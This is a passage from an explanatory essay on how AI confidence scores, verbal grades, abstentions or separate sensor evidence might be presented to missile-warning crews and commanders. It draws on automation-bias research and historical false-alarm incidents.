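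Surveys of trust are weaker evidence because it is unclear how closely stated trust matches actual use of automation, as Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) note in their study of 17 military aviators in a simulator. One such survey, Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), found that officers at two US war colleges trusted AI more when humans kept some control and international bodies supervised its use.

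Warning crews cannot look at a missile directly, and after years of correct results they might behave like the thesis participants whose AI had never failed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Showing crews a failure in training might help, but it might also make them reject a real warning. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

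### A number, a grade, an abstention or the evidence

Confidence percentages make the most sense for operators sorting tracks, because testers can check those scores against real launches and a wrong score usually does little harm. A president told that there is a 90% chance of an attack would have a precise figure that nobody could have checked.

NORAD's "high confidence" is coarser than a percentage, but it means that two kinds of sensor confirmed the launch, which officers can verify. Officers couldn't do that check if software labeled every score above 90% "high". Under the procedure Global Zero describes, whoever set the cutoff for "medium" would also decide when officers call the president.

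Software could instead abstain when its confidence is low and leave the track to the crew. If it abstained on 2% of the Space Force's roughly 217 tracks a day, crews would have about four extra decisions a day. In a large attack, unfamiliar conditions could make it abstain on 300 tracks at once, when the crew would have the least time to examine them.

The remaining option is to show the infrared and radar evidence separately, with a likelihood ratio for each. In June 1980, officers recognized the false attack partly by checking the sensors. But a commander with 30 seconds cannot study much evidence, and Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information in front of them, and may have no time to ask during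 a crisis. A display should therefore mark which findings came from software.

Separate sensor findings and the existing verbal grade look safer for a commander than a single probability of attack, but none of these experiments compared the four formats or used missile warning crews. The Space Force could test the formats by replaying the same events to crews on different displays, including some events with high scores that are wrong.
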